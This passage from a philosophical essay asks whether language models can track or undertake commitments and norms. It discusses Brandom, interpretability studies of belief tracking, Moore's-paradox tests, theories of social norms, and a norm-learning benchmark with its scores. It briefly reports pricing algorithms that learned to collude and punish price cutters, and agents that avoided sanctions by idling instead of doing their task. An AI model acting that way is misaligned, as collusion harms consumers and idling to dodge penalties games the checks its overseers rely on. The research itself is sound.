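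Schaefer replies that animals face a similar problem and cope with it. A pet dog can learn that it will be punished for lying on the bed, but not while its master is out, and that the slam of a certain car door means he is back. A lioness stalking a zebra doesn't consider whether the pebble by her paw is smaller than the zebra or whether to spin round three times, though a circus could train her to spin for food. Schaefer needs only an ability similar enough to build the human one from, and the lioness plausibly has it, even if, as Brandom could say, she has never ignored a fridgeon. Schaefer also points out that Brandom says little about why the ability to ignore could not be broken down into simpler ones.

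Brandom contrasts building an ability by algorithm with acquiring it through training. In training, a teacher prompts a learner, the learner responds, and the teacher's reaction changes how the learner will respond in future. The teacher doesn't need a recipe for turning the old abilities into the new one. Success also depends on the learner, since lessons that teach a child to talk have little effect on a cat. The later training of a language model has the same form, because the model responds to a prompt, the response gets a score, and an algorithm changes the weights. Brandom's argument is therefore aimed at assembling language from known parts and leaves open whether a machine could acquire language by training.

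However, a trained network still runs on a computer that only does arithmetic and follows instructions. If the network can use language, then an algorithm built from non-linguistic abilities can use language, even though nobody could have written it by hand. Brandom might reply that the network only appears to use language, or that billions of multiplications do not explain talking. The second point seems right, but it concerns how to define language use, not how to implement it. His premise about ignoring also supports the view that the network uses language. A chatbot can discuss fridgeons when asked about them and leave them out when asked whether a floor will support a piano. If that counts as ignoring them, then by Brandom's own reasoning only a language user could do it.

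### Forecasting a challenge

Training also gives a model a reason to track commitments, because they affect what people write next. Suppose a speaker is equally likely to be asserting p or merely supposing it for the sake of argument. Only if she asserts it does she have to defend it. She then says "so, given p", a phrase that has a probability of 0.6 if she is asserting and 0.2 if she is supposing. The probability that she is asserting rises to

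(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75.

Suppose a challenge, such as "How do you know?", follows assertions with probability 0.4 and suppositions with probability 0.05. The best forecast of a challenge is then

0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.3125.

Before she used the phrase, it was 0.225. She is either asserting p or not, and the figure of 0.75 expresses the forecaster's uncertainty about which, not a three-quarters commitment on her part.

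More evidence about what she is doing would improve the forecast further. Under the logarithmic penalty used in pretraining, a model that forecasts whether a challenge will come from the phrase alone has an average penalty of about 0.62. If it could always tell assertions from suppositions, it would forecast 0.4 for assertions and 0.05 for suppositions, and the average penalty would fall to about 0.55. Training therefore favours a model that uses other clues, such as whether the speaker began with "Let's imagine".

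A model could do all this without representing assertion, by storing the number 0.3125 alongside the phrase, but the table of stored numbers would grow quickly. With ten clues that may each be present or absent and twenty possible consequences, a full table needs 2¹⁰ × 20 = 20,480 forecasts. A model that first infers whether the speaker is asserting needs one starting probability, two numbers for each clue and two for each consequence, or 1 + 20 + 40 = 61. This assumes that, once it is settled whether she is asserting, the clues carry no further information about one another or about the consequences. Ross's tribe got the same kind of reduction from the word "tû-tû".

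Good prediction can thus require tracking the score, at least for a system with limited memory and data. It is still an open question whether a given network tracks the score or relies on a collection of shortcuts.

### Modelling the score and keeping it

Even if a network tracks the score, critics can reply that modelling how others keep score is not the same as keeping it. Someone could listen through the wall of the fabric shop and write down Ben's score for Ana and Ana's score for herself. She may predict correctly that Ben will stop relying on what Ana says about the swatch. But she never relies on Ana or challenges her, and she doesn't need a view of her own about whether the swatch is red. Ben needs one, because he uses his own beliefs to work out what follows from Ana's claims. If everyone in the shop makes the same mistake, the eavesdropper has to predict it, and correcting it would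 make her forecasts worse.

The reply seems right about a base model, which often predicts a comment thread about discounts best by continuing with the wrong percentage. A chatbot is a harder case. If a user says that two cuts of 20% make 40%, a good chatbot answers 36%, and if the user then prices the $100 coat at $60, it objects. It appears to assess the user's claim by its own view of the sum, as Ben would. A critic could say that it is only predicting what a helpful assistant would write, but users receive the correction and may act on it, whereas nobody in the shop hears from the eavesdropper.

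A system can also keep the score outside the network. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) describes one that stores each speaker's commitments in a list. Making a claim adds it to the speaker's list, and retracting it removes it. A speaker who retracts her opening claim, or concedes her opponent's, ends the dialogue. A language model, instructed to act as a "commitment update manager", makes each update in a separate call.

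This scorekeeping is limited. The system keeps one official list for each speaker, whereas Brandom's scorekeepers can disagree. Before adding a claim, the system is supposed to check whether the list already entails it, but the test in the prompt is whether the claim is "already in or semantically similar to" the list. "The swatch is red" and "The swatch is orange" are similar but incompatible. *Strategic Dialogue Assessment* (2025) counts what speakers imply, which a list of explicit claims would miss, as well as what they state. For example, if a lawyer asks a witness whether he has ever had a Swiss bank account and he answers "My company had one", he suggests that he had none himself.

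### Looking inside the models

Researchers have to examine a network's internal states to find out whether the network itself tracks what speakers believe or have committed themselves to. Millière and Buckner hold that a state represents something only if it carries information about that thing and the system uses the information. They add that a representation must be able to be wrong, which requires a standard for what the state is supposed to track. They suggest that a history of selection, including training, could supply this standard. Most experiments so far concern belief.

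Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct short stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, and asked what one character believed a container held. They then copied the model's internal state at the final token from one story into another. In the story they copied from, the correct answer was tea, which came first. In the story they copied into, beer came first and coffee second, and the correct answer was coffee.

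If the copied state contained the word "tea" itself, the model should have answered "tea". Copying the state from after layer 56 did produce that answer, but copying it from layers 34 to 52 produced "beer", which was not the correct answer to either story. The state at those layers seems to have represented something like "the drink that came first", and the model then looked up that drink in the story it was reading. When a story said that one character could see what the other was doing, a further lookup added the observed character's actions to what the observer knew.

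This is strong evidence that the model uses a systematic method rather than just associating names with nearby drinks. But the stories were simple, and the researchers analysed only 80 examples, all of which the model had answered correctly, so the results show how it succeeds but not how often. It also remained unclear whether the method was specific to beliefs.

*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) tested this with three kinds of prompt. In the first, a character looks away while someone moves an object, so her belief goes out of date. In the second, a photograph goes out of date in the same way. The third was Python code, where `b = a.copy()` preserves the old contents of a list when `a` changes, while `b = a` does not. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the researchers measured how much each attention head, a component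 that moves information between tokens, contributed to registering that a representation no longer matched the world. The pattern of contributions was similar in all three tasks. The correlation was 0.90 between belief and code and 0.76 between belief and photographs, where 1 would be a perfect match.

They then calculated how the outputs of 22 of these heads differ when a photograph is out of date, and added that difference while the model was reading stories about beliefs. This shifted the model towards the alternative answer by 23.2 logits (units on a logarithmic scale), compared with 20.9 for the difference calculated from belief stories. Transfer in the other direction was weaker. The difference from belief stories had 68% as much effect on photograph prompts as the difference from photographs, and 36% as much effect on code prompts as the difference from code.

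A scorekeeper like Ben needs something like this mechanism to distinguish how things are from how Ana takes them to be. But Ana is also answerable for what she says. If she tells a customer that a roll is on the top shelf after someone has moved it, the customer can challenge her, and she then has to defend her claim or withdraw it. An out-of-date photograph has no such obligation. A mechanism that works in the same way for beliefs, photographs and copied lists can register what Ana would say, but it does not by itself register what she is answerable for. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the models also have mechanisms specific to belief.

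Other results suggest that these abilities are real but uneven. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) tested 41 open-weight models and found that training on text can make a model sensitive to what characters believe. People showed a considerably larger effect, which no model fully accounted for. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that two small models represented the reader's own view of a story fairly stably, but their representations of characters' beliefs changed with irrelevant details of the prompt. The survey also notes that models do not always act on their correct predictions about what others think. A model acting as a scorekeeper might correctly say that Ann expects a meeting at three and still fail to tell her that it has moved to two.

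### Saying it and not believing it

The philosopher G. E. Moore made famous a sentence that tests more directly whether models understand assertion: "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." Both halves could be true, but asserting them together would be absurd. In Brandom's terms, the speaker undertakes a commitment while refusing to acknowledge it.

In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested sentences like this on Claude Haiku 5.5 and eleven open-weight models from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families. The models generally rated such sentences as making more sense than contradictions but less than ordinary statements, as people do.

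The researchers then kept the words the same and changed what the speaker was doing. A pupil called Robin reads "The side gate is closed" aloud from a worksheet and adds "but I don't believe that". Robin has not asserted that the gate is closed, so the oddness should disappear. The models' acceptance rate for the sentence rose by 53 percentage points when they reasoned before answering, and by 40 when they did not. For an ordinary sentence in the same setting, the increases were only 6 and 15 points. So most of the models distinguished between words that commit a speaker and the same words used without commitment. That counts against the stronger reading of premise 4, at least if "regularities" means regularities in the wording.

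A further test gives more support to the critics. The researchers asked each model how likely Robin would be to say various sentences in each of twelve situations. Separately, they asked which situations she could be in, given that she had said a particular sentence. When predicting what she would say, most models followed the norm that people should assert only what they believe. For instance, if Robin has good evidence that a glass walkway is safe but doesn't believe it, the models predicted that she would say it is not safe. Yet when interpreting "The walkway is safe, but I don't believe that", many answered that she could be in this same situation.

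Reasoning made the mismatch worse. Pooled by family, the models with reasoning turned on accepted between 27% and 58% of the situations in which, by their own answers, Robin would not have said the sentence. In the tests of wording and context, Qwen and Haiku named Moore in more than 89% of their written reasoning. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models learned the paradox "as a fact about sentences, not as a requirement on speakers".

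This is some of the best evidence that models know about norms of assertion without holding speakers to them, but it is not decisive. Three of the twelve models were consistent in every situation with reasoning turned off, and one of those three stayed consistent with reasoning turned on. The researchers did not test the largest proprietary models. They also compared each model's interpretations with its own predictions, not with what people do, and people may be inconsistent in the same way.

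None of these experiments separates what someone believes she owes from what she actually owes. A test could use two stories about a loan, identical except that in one, Ben has forgiven Ann's debt but has not yet told her. Ann believes she owes him money in both stories, but she is right in only one. Researchers could copy a model's internal state from one story to the other and ask whether Ann owes Ben anything, and then whether she thinks she does. If the first answer changed and the second stayed the same, the model would be tracking the debt itself, not just Ann's belief about it.

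## The reply that norms are patterns kept in place by sanctions

In the two stories about Ann's loan, the debt disappears because Ben forgives it. Forgiving is something people do, so one could reply that a debt is just a pattern in how people behave, including how they react to one another. Several theories in philosophy and the social sciences define norms in roughly this way. If one of them is right, premise 1 is false, because the right kind of regularity does determine what is correct. Premise 3 is also false, because treating people as bound is part of that regularity.

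### A dropped call and a broken deal

Suppose two people are talking on the phone when the line goes dead. If both call back, both get a busy signal, and if both wait, the conversation doesn't resume. Each would rather the other paid for the call, but would rather pay than not talk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives this case payoffs of 2 for the person who waits, 1 for the person who calls, and 0 for both if they do the same thing. People could solve the problem by always having the original caller ring back.

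David Lewis gave the best-known analysis of such arrangements in his 1969 book on convention. A regularity R in how a population behaves in a recurring situation is a convention if the following five things are true and are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on:

1. Everyone conforms to R.
2. Everyone expects the others to conform to R.
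3. Everyone has roughly the same preferences among the possible combinations of actions.
4. Everyone wants full conformity to R, provided that at most one person would otherwise break it.
5. There is an alternative, R′, that nobody could follow at the same time as R, and everyone would want full conformity to R′ if at most one person would otherwise break that.

On the phone, R′ is that the person who received the call rings back. Neither arrangement needs any punishment to survive, because a person who breaks it while the other keeps to it only loses the conversation. (Lewis later relaxed the definition to allow occasional exceptions.)

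The five conditions contain no normative words, and the philosophers Margaret Gilbert and Andrei Marmor object that the conditions therefore leave out what people should do. Lewis had anticipated this objection. He argued that someone who breaks a convention acts against her own preferences and other people's, and that one ought to satisfy both, other things being equal. He added that people who see her break it will tend to reproach or distrust her. Gilbert answered that this shows only that conventions tend to become norms. Besides, the "ought" in Lewis's argument comes from a separate principle about satisfying preferences, and someone who rejected that principle could still accept all five conditions.

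In "The Rules We Live By", the first chapter of *The Grammar of Society*, Bicchieri (2006) reserves the term "social norm" for cases where conforming can go against self-interest. A trading floor has both conventions and social norms. Traders follow a convention when they signal with their fingers how many shares they want. A trader who gets the signal wrong misses a trade, but nobody condemns her. Suppose instead that she signals correctly, buys the shares, and denies the deal after the price falls. She gains at the seller's expense, so self-interest alone will not maintain a rule against such denials.

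On Bicchieri's definition, a rule for situations like this is a social norm in a population if enough people meet two conditions:

1. They know that the rule exists and that it applies to the situation.
2. They prefer to follow it on condition that (a) they believe enough others follow it, and (b) they believe enough others expect them to follow it. For some people, (b) also has to include the belief that those others want them to follow it and may sanction them.

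The population follows the norm if enough of these people think the conditions in 2 hold. Suppose two traders each gain 3 if both honour their deals and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, that trader gains 4 and the other gains 0. A selfish trader does better by cheating whatever the other does. A trader who follows a norm of honouring deals likes it best when both honour them, then when both cheat, then when she cheats alone, and least when she alone is cheated. If both traders have these preferences, both honouring their deals and both cheating are stable outcomes, and which one they reach depends on what they expect of each other.

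A norm can therefore exist without anyone visibly following it. Bicchieri cites the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's account of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who mended leaking roofs at night so that nobody could offer help they would later have to repay. An observer counting repayments would have found few, even though the norm of repaying favours explains why people mended their roofs at night.

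Her definition relies on people's beliefs, and the beliefs in (b) are often about obligation. For example, a trader may believe that her colleagues think she *ought* to honour the deal. This need not make the definition circular, since a sociologist who doesn't believe in ghosts can still describe a society that fears them. But the definition doesn't explain what the traders believe when they believe that someone has an obligation, and a full reduction of commitment would have to explain this.

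### What a person such as Alice does

Lewis and Bicchieri both start from people's preferences. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues try to do without them in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026). Most of the group published an earlier version, *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, in 2024. In their account, each person has something like a trained language model in her brain. She predicts what someone like her would do next, and then does it.

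In their formalism, a person receives an observation o and produces an action a, both in the form of text. In between come intermediate thoughts z₁ to zₙ. The network p generates each thought from everything before it, and then generates the action:

zₖ ~ p(· | o, z₁, …, zₖ₋₁)

a ~ p(· | o, z₁, …, zₙ)

The sign "~" means that the item on the left is a random draw from the probabilities on the right. The full version also specifies how earlier thoughts become a prompt. Some thoughts come from memory instead, when the person retrieves the stored episode that best matches her current situation. Afterwards she stores the new episode too.

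In their example, Alice sees an apple and a banana. She remembers that she is hungry and likes apples, and the likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save it for him, she will probably eat the banana. A remembered rule against eating apples would have a stronger effect and come to mind in many more situations. If the table held an apple and a plate, she would not need a memory to stop her from eating the plate, because that knowledge is in the network's weights.

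The intermediate thoughts are often answers to questions. Leibo and colleagues think people usually ask what kind of situation they are in, what kind of person they are, and then "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?" They do not claim that people literally talk to themselves this way.

Leibo and colleagues define norms in three steps. A convention, an idea they take from Ruth Millikan, is behaviour that people reproduce because of precedent. In principle, one could test for it by editing memories. Suppose Alice remembers ten colleagues shaking hands with a visitor. If changing six of the handshakes to bows makes her more likely to bow, and changing eight makes her more likely still, then precedent is guiding her. A sanction is speech or action that expresses approval or disapproval, and it works by changing what others are likely to do. Telling a friend that the prime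 minister behaved disgracefully affects what the friend will tolerate from the next one, even though it does not punish the prime minister. Behaviour is normative when a convention of sanctioning encourages it or discourages the alternative, and that convention holds among strangers, not just within a family. In the village with the hut, the norm about leaves would consist in villagers beating anyone who enters without one because villagers have done so before.

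The formal condition for a sanction is too broad, because it counts any information from other people that makes the more likely of two actions the less likely one. Bob's request to save the apple meets this condition, and so would a warning that the apple was rotten, but neither expresses disapproval. Leibo and colleagues can fall back on their informal definition, which mentions disapproval, but then they have to explain what disapproval is. They say that people learn from their surroundings which signals count as approving or disapproving. This explains how a child learns to recognise a frown, but not what makes a frown a judgement that someone has done wrong.

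They want the theory to explain five facts about norms:

| Fact | Example | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Norms depend on context | Loud talk is fine outdoors and rude in a cinema | The situation and the person's role are part of the pattern she completes |
| Their content is largely arbitrary | Mourners wear black | Any pattern of sanctioning can acquire the weight of precedent |
| People mostly follow them automatically | People lower their voices indoors | Practice builds the pattern into the network, so little thought is needed |
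| They can change quickly | In one experiment, a minority of about 25% was enough to convert a whole group to its convention | Everyone who switches adds a precedent for the others |
| Sanctions support them | Gossip, smiles, prison | This follows from the definition of a norm |

The first four explanations are reasonable, though Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that economists can explain many of the same facts with preferences and payoffs. They define norms in a way that makes the fifth true by definition, so it isn't really an explanation.

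The theory also strengthens the parity argument. If people act by completing patterns, premise 4 applies to a borrower as much as to a chatbot, so it cannot show that only the chatbot is unable to undertake a commitment.

### Fast traders and high prices

Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, want a definition that assumes nothing about what goes on inside the participants. They adapt it from work on animals by Evan Westra and colleagues. In their view, a norm has three features:

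1. It is a regularity in how a community behaves.
2. The community maintains it socially. Its members can affect one another, each has a stake (something it acts as if it cares about), and they can reward or punish one another by affecting those stakes.
3. It is one of several possible equilibria, so that similar communities in similar conditions can settle on different regularities.

A researcher can test whether behaviour becomes less varied across the group, whether the regularity disappears when members can no longer affect what the others stand to gain or lose, and whether the system settles on different outcomes when run many times from similar starting points. A regularity that persists without this influence can still count as a norm if the same community used to enforce it. When every animal in a dry region drinks at the only pool, the regularity fails the second test because the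 landscape produces it.

The third test excludes races. Trading firms compete to react to price changes a few milliseconds before their rivals. A dedicated cable cut a signal's round-trip time between Chicago and New York from 16 milliseconds to 13, and microwave links then cut it to 8.5. Each firm's speed affects the others' profits, so the firms have stakes and can affect one another's stakes. But competition always pushes them toward the highest speed technology allows. If all the firms agreed to slow down, the first to break the agreement would profit, and the others could not punish it for being fast. Anagnou and Salge conclude that the race is not a norm. Changing the market's rules, for example by processing orders in batches at intervals, would end the race.

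Emilio Calvano and colleagues had learning algorithms set prices repeatedly in a simulated market. The algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level, and when one cut its price, the others punished it with a temporary price war. Across 1,000 runs with identical settings, the prices they settled on varied. Unlike the trading firms, the algorithms could sanction one another, and a group's history helped determine which price it enforced.

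Both cases involve competitors under pressure from one another, but only one could have turned out differently. This contrast reveals a difficulty with the third condition. Anagnou and Salge cite survey data from over 300 Indian villages in which labourers paid landowners a share of the crop. Nearly everyone within a village used the same terms, but the terms differed between villages with similar soil and rainfall. So the size of the share meets the third condition. But suppose that every village, however often history were rerun, punished labourers who handed over nothing. Then "pay half" would be a norm and "pay what you owe" would not, although the second seems to be the more basic commitment. Anagnou and Salge could reply that they are defining only social norms, not all obligations. Bicchieri similarly separates social norms from moral rules, such as the ban on killing one's relatives,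 which people follow whether or not others do. But a theory of commitment has to include the obligation to pay one's debts.

### Beating the wrong man

The main objection to these definitions is that a sanction can be a mistake. Suppose the village's rule is that no one may go into the hut without a leaf, and in one year the villagers beat twenty people whom they saw leave the hut empty-handed. Fifteen had gone in without a leaf, but the other five had brought one and left it inside, so they hadn't broken the rule. Someone who works out the norm from the beatings alone should conclude that the village forbids coming out without a leaf, since that rule fits all twenty beatings and the actual rule fits only fifteen. But if the villagers found the five leaves in the hut, they would presumably apologise to the people who had brought them.

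One problem with this reply is that people punish what someone appears to have done, which may differ from what they did. Critics have made this point against the German philosopher Peter Stemmer, who argued in several works that moral obligation rests on sanctions. In *Moral, moralisches Müssen und Sanktionen* (2017), he re-examined the theory in response to five objections.

Leibo and colleagues have a good reply to the case of the five leaves. In their model, a villager remembers a beating along with the reason for it, something like "He went in without a leaf, so we beat him." The norm concerns the action in that description, and in five cases the description is false. The theory can allow for this mistake about what happened without using the word "ought".

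But the reply assumes that the villagers' words distinguish the two offences. Leibo and colleagues treat two phrases as similar in meaning in a given context if swapping them hardly changes what the network predicts next. If it never occurred to anyone that a visitor might leave his leaf behind, "went in without a leaf" and "came out without a leaf" could count as the same offence by this test. In that case, the five would have no complaint until somebody found the leaves.

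In a harder case, nobody is wrong about the facts. Suppose a man from a hated family brings a fresh leaf, everyone sees it, and they beat him anyway. They do the same whenever one of his relatives comes. If someone asks about the rule, they all say that a visitor with a leaf may go in, so by their own rule they are beating people they shouldn't.

Leibo and colleagues' definition implies that the village has a norm against this family entering the hut, because it has a conventional pattern of punishing them for it. One can add that the village also has a norm of letting in people with leaves. But the definition gives no reason to say that the beatings break the rule about leaves rather than add an exception to it. Anagnou and Salge might favour the exception, since they measure norms by what members of a group do, not what they say. Yet the man can appeal to the rule that the villagers recite,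 and some of them might be ashamed when he does.

Bicchieri can better explain the shame. She distinguishes recognising a punishment as legitimate from merely noticing that people punish, and says that only the first presupposes accepting a norm. The man complains that the beating is illegitimate under a rule the villagers accept. This explanation seems right, but "legitimate" is a normative word, so her account faces the same dilemma about sanctions that Brandom's critics raised against him.

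### Punishing the punishers

As with the simple sanction theory, a defender can look for the missing distinction in how people treat punishers, such as whether the villagers scold anyone who beats a man carrying a leaf. Westra and colleagues call such a pattern "recursive" because it governs how people maintain another pattern. The political scientist Robert Axelrod had earlier studied "metanorms", under which people punish those who fail to punish.

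Adding sanctions on sanctioners gives a researcher something to test, since wrongful beatings should become more common if the scolding stops.

But it does not help the hated family, because nobody scolds the people who beat them. Villagers might even sneer at a neighbour who refused to join in. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson showed that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour in a group, and the same seems to be true of punishing punishers. Anagnou and Salge describe a simulation in which language models played a game where they could cheat and punish one another. In two of the ten runs where prompts made the players very bold and vengeful, almost everyone cheated, and players who punished cheating were themselves punished, which protected the cheats.

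The defender might appeal instead to what the villagers would do if someone calmly reminded them of their rule. Perhaps they would stop the beating, but the reminder would have this effect because they already take the rule to determine whom they may beat. If the defender counts only the reactions people would have once they applied their rule correctly, he has put correctness back into the definition.

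How much this matters depends on the norm. Suppose nobody in the village would ever object to beating the family, even after long reflection, and everyone stopped saying that anyone with a leaf may enter. Then it would be reasonable to say that the village had changed its rule, even though the new rule was cruel, just as the queen's shilling would have been a gift if everyone had taken it for one. So for customs, a pattern of sanctions that includes sanctions on sanctioners may come close to settling what is correct by the group's own standards. But if the total interest on the $10,000 loan were wrong, scolding anyone who disagreed with it would not make it right.

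### Rationality as a local custom

Leibo and colleagues extend their theory to reasoning. They argue that listing one's options, working out the consequences and choosing the best is a norm of particular communities, such as economists and engineers. Journals reject an economist's paper if it violates the accepted axioms of choice, and a manager who cannot produce a cost-benefit analysis may get into trouble. People elsewhere achieve good results by other means. The Hadza, for example, get most of their meat by hunting with bows. Their expert bow makers did not know some of the trade-offs in bow design, and most of those interviewed justified their choices with remarks such as "it is the Hadza way".

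These examples support the modest claim that communities teach and enforce different ways of making decisions. Leibo and colleagues go further and call a thought or action rational if it is a probable completion of the pattern, given the community's norms for reasoning. They add that its members ultimately control what is rational through sanctions.

The theory's proponents say it should be preferred by Occam's razor, the principle that the simpler of two equally good explanations is better, because it needs only pattern completion, whereas economists need both a drive to maximise something and a list of what people want. (One could object that a network trained on a whole culture's writing is not a simple assumption.) But if their account of rationality is right, Occam's razor is itself a norm that some communities enforce, and it would be rational to reject their theory in a community that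 rewarded elaborate ones.

That result is odd, but it does not refute the theory. A belief can be true even if the standards that led someone to it are local. A biologist who learned from her teachers to value simple explanations may still be right about cells. In the 2024 paper, Leibo and colleagues also follow the philosopher Richard Rorty in writing that they are not describing how humans "really are" and that a theory "can only be judged by its usefulness". On that view, they can recommend the theory without claiming that it is true in some deeper sense. But the theory then gives less support to the claim that people are themselves pattern-tracking systems, since a useful model of a person may work differently from the person.

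A theory's usefulness also has to depend on more than whether a community approves of it. Suppose the theory predicted that a minority of 25% would overturn a convention, and in repeated trials it took 40%. Reviewers who liked the theory could go on praising it, but the prediction would still be wrong. Leibo and colleagues partly allow for this when they note that scientists have norms of deferring to feedback from the physical world. Those norms explain why scientists pay attention to failed predictions, but not why the predictions fail.

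One of Leibo and colleagues' own examples shows the same thing. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, which in the model is the quick, highly probable completion. Leibo and colleagues nevertheless call it incorrect, because the answer is 5 cents. Ten cents would be wrong even in a community that praised everyone who said it and mocked everyone who said 5, because if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.00, which is only 90 cents more. So it would not be enough to reply that "incorrect" just expresses the norms of school arithmetic.

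## Experiments on learning norms from other agents' reactions

A language model's training text covers norms such as queueing, tipping and lowering one's voice in a cinema, so a model that handles these norms well may only be repeating what people wrote. Normative competence is the ability to learn from interaction which norms a community enforces, and to act on them. Testing it requires norms the learner cannot have met before. Psychologists had already used such norms to test small children.

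### A puppet that plays the game wrongly

Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008), in *The Sources of Normativity*, taught made-up games to two- and three-year-olds, 24 of each age. In a game called "daxing", an adult used a wooden bat to push a block across a board into a gutter. The adult also tilted the board so that the block slid into the gutter, and treated this as a mistake. After the child took a turn, a puppet called Max arrived, said he was going to dax, and tilted the board. In the control version, the adult presented pushing and tilting as two things one could do with the block, and Max said only that he was going to show the child something.

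Max did the same thing in both versions, but the three-year-olds objected far more often when he was supposed to be daxing, with remarks such as "It does not go like this!" The two-year-olds also objected more in that version, though mostly with commands such as "Take the stick!" In a second study, another group of three-year-olds learned a game with building blocks, and Max then used the blocks for ordinary building. The children protested much more if he had said he was joining the game than if he had said he wasn't. They seemed to regard building as a mistake only for someone playing the game.

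A child who picks up the bat and pushes the block may just be copying the adult. As Rakoczy and colleagues point out, imitation doesn't show whether the child thinks "this is how people usually do it" or "this is how it should be done". When a child corrects Max, however, the child is treating what he did as incorrect, which is a normative attitude. *The emergence of human prosociality* similarly argues that people may follow a norm only to avoid sanctions, but that this motive doesn't explain why onlookers unaffected by a violation would enforce the norm.

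Protest is not conclusive either. In *Young children's protest*, Brandl, Esken and colleagues (2015) suggest that the children may have been defending the adult's authority, helping a puppet who seemed unable to play, or reacting to the mismatch between what Max said and what he did. They cite a study in which a puppet could not hold the stick because its hands were tied. Children offered this puppet more help but made no fewer of the remarks that researchers count as normative protest. Some later experiments avoid these problems. For instance, three-year-olds protested when a puppet tore up another puppet's drawing, even though this broke no newly taught rule and the puppet had said it would do so.

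*Rethinking Norm Psychology* explains the children's protests without crediting them with grasping a rule. On its account, children find unexpected movements unpleasant and have learned through reinforcement that "No!" and "must" are "pushy words" that make other people change what they are doing. It adds that children in these experiments have too little evidence that the adult's way is the normal one. That objection fits the daxing experiment poorly, because the adult there marked tilting as a mistake. But the reinforcement explanation can account for the control version, since Max's announcement may have changed what the children expected him to do. So protest is better evidence of a normative attitude than imitation is, though a defender of regularism can still redescribe it in terms of expectation and reinforcement.

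Children seem to form expectations about sanctions before they impose any. Köster and Hepach (2024), in *Preverbal infants' understanding of social norms*, measured the pupils of 11-month-olds and found signs of surprise when a group shunned someone who had behaved like everyone else or welcomed someone who had behaved differently.

### A café with a hidden rule

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of normative competence for AI systems. A newcomer enters a simulated café, laid out as a grid, where other agents are ordering, sitting down and leaving. At each step, the newcomer can move in one of four directions or wait. A hidden norm forbids some moves but doesn't block them. Any agent that makes a forbidden move gets a red X that everyone can see, and the newcomer also loses 20 points if it gets one. Each task has two goals worth 10 points each, such as taking a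 seat and then leaving, so a single violation cancels the reward for the whole task.

The 50 norms are arbitrary, so a model cannot succeed by recalling familiar etiquette. They fall into four families: where agents may go, how or when they may move, how they must line up, and who gets which door or seat.

The newcomer spends 200 steps in the café, writing down its best guess at the norm as it goes. One of the other agents ignores the norm, so the newcomer can watch violations. For each norm, the researchers then freeze the newcomer's last guess and test it in six new episodes, three in the café and three in another setting. In every test, the shortest route breaks the norm, so a newcomer cannot comply by luck.

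The table gives the percentage of café tests in which the newcomer completed its task without any violation.

| Family | Norms | Example | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol, given the norm | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Leave only by the left door | 69.4 | 69.4 | 36.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Procedure | 11 | Never move three turns in a row | 48.5 | 45.5 | 0.0 | 84.8 | 100.0 |
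| Coordination | 16 | Queue in a zigzag | 66.7 | 20.8 | 37.5 | 91.7 | 88.0 |
| Allocation | 11 | Orange shirts use the left door, green the bottom, blue the right | 30.3 | 48.5 | 15.2 | 84.8 | 67.0 |
| All | 50 | | 55.3 | 44.0 | 24.0 | 90.7 | 88.0 |

Navigation was not the main difficulty, since Opus 5 reached 95.7% of its goals and GPT-5.6 Sol's score more than doubled when the researchers told it the norm. What the models learned mostly carried over to new places, where Opus 5 still scored 51.3%. Four smaller models scored 4% or less in either setting. Developers have released stronger models since these tests, so the scores may understate what the best current systems can do.

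Li and colleagues tested people to check that humans could learn the norms at all. Fifty people each tried two of 25 randomly chosen norms, which is about four attempts per norm. Because the human figures are the best result for each norm, they do not show that a typical person would beat Opus 5.

Li and colleagues also trained simpler neural networks by trial and error for a million steps on each norm. Without penalties, these networks reached at least 98% of their goals in the café and broke the norms freely. When penalties were added, they waited on more than half of their steps, and in about a fifth of the tests they did nothing but wait. Waiting let them avoid sanctions without learning the norm, which is why the main score also requires the newcomer to finish its task.

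### Watching others get it wrong

The language models' guesses about the norm improved most after the newcomer's own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after other agents' permitted moves. Li and colleagues measured this by having GPT-5.6 Sol rate how closely each guess matched the real norm. In contrast, most human participants said that they had relied on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own mistakes.

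In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that agents must not move within six squares of anyone from another social group. It kept this rule for 56 steps while other agents made 173 such moves without getting a red X. It revised the rule only when its own next move drew a penalty.

The way the models received the evidence may explain part of this. According to the paper's appendix, the prompt stated in words when the newcomer had received a sanction, whereas sanctions on other agents appeared only as marks in the picture. The model's notes on recent steps also recorded the newcomer's own sanctions, and they went back only ten steps, apart from a few older violations. So a model could have neglected other agents' sanctions because it had trouble reading or retaining them, rather than because it failed to infer that they mattered. Presenting both kinds of sanction in the same form would help settle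 this.

Training helped only a little. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. One exercise was to judge whether another agent's proposed move would break the norm, and training raised accuracy on unfamiliar norms from 53.4%, close to chance, to 79.9%. But a model trained on this exercise alone never completed a café task without a violation. The best-performing model also practiced choosing permitted moves, and it completed 7 of 51 tests (13.7%) without a violation. Even then, the model hardly revised its guesses after watching others. A larger model might gain more from the same training.

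### A password to the debate

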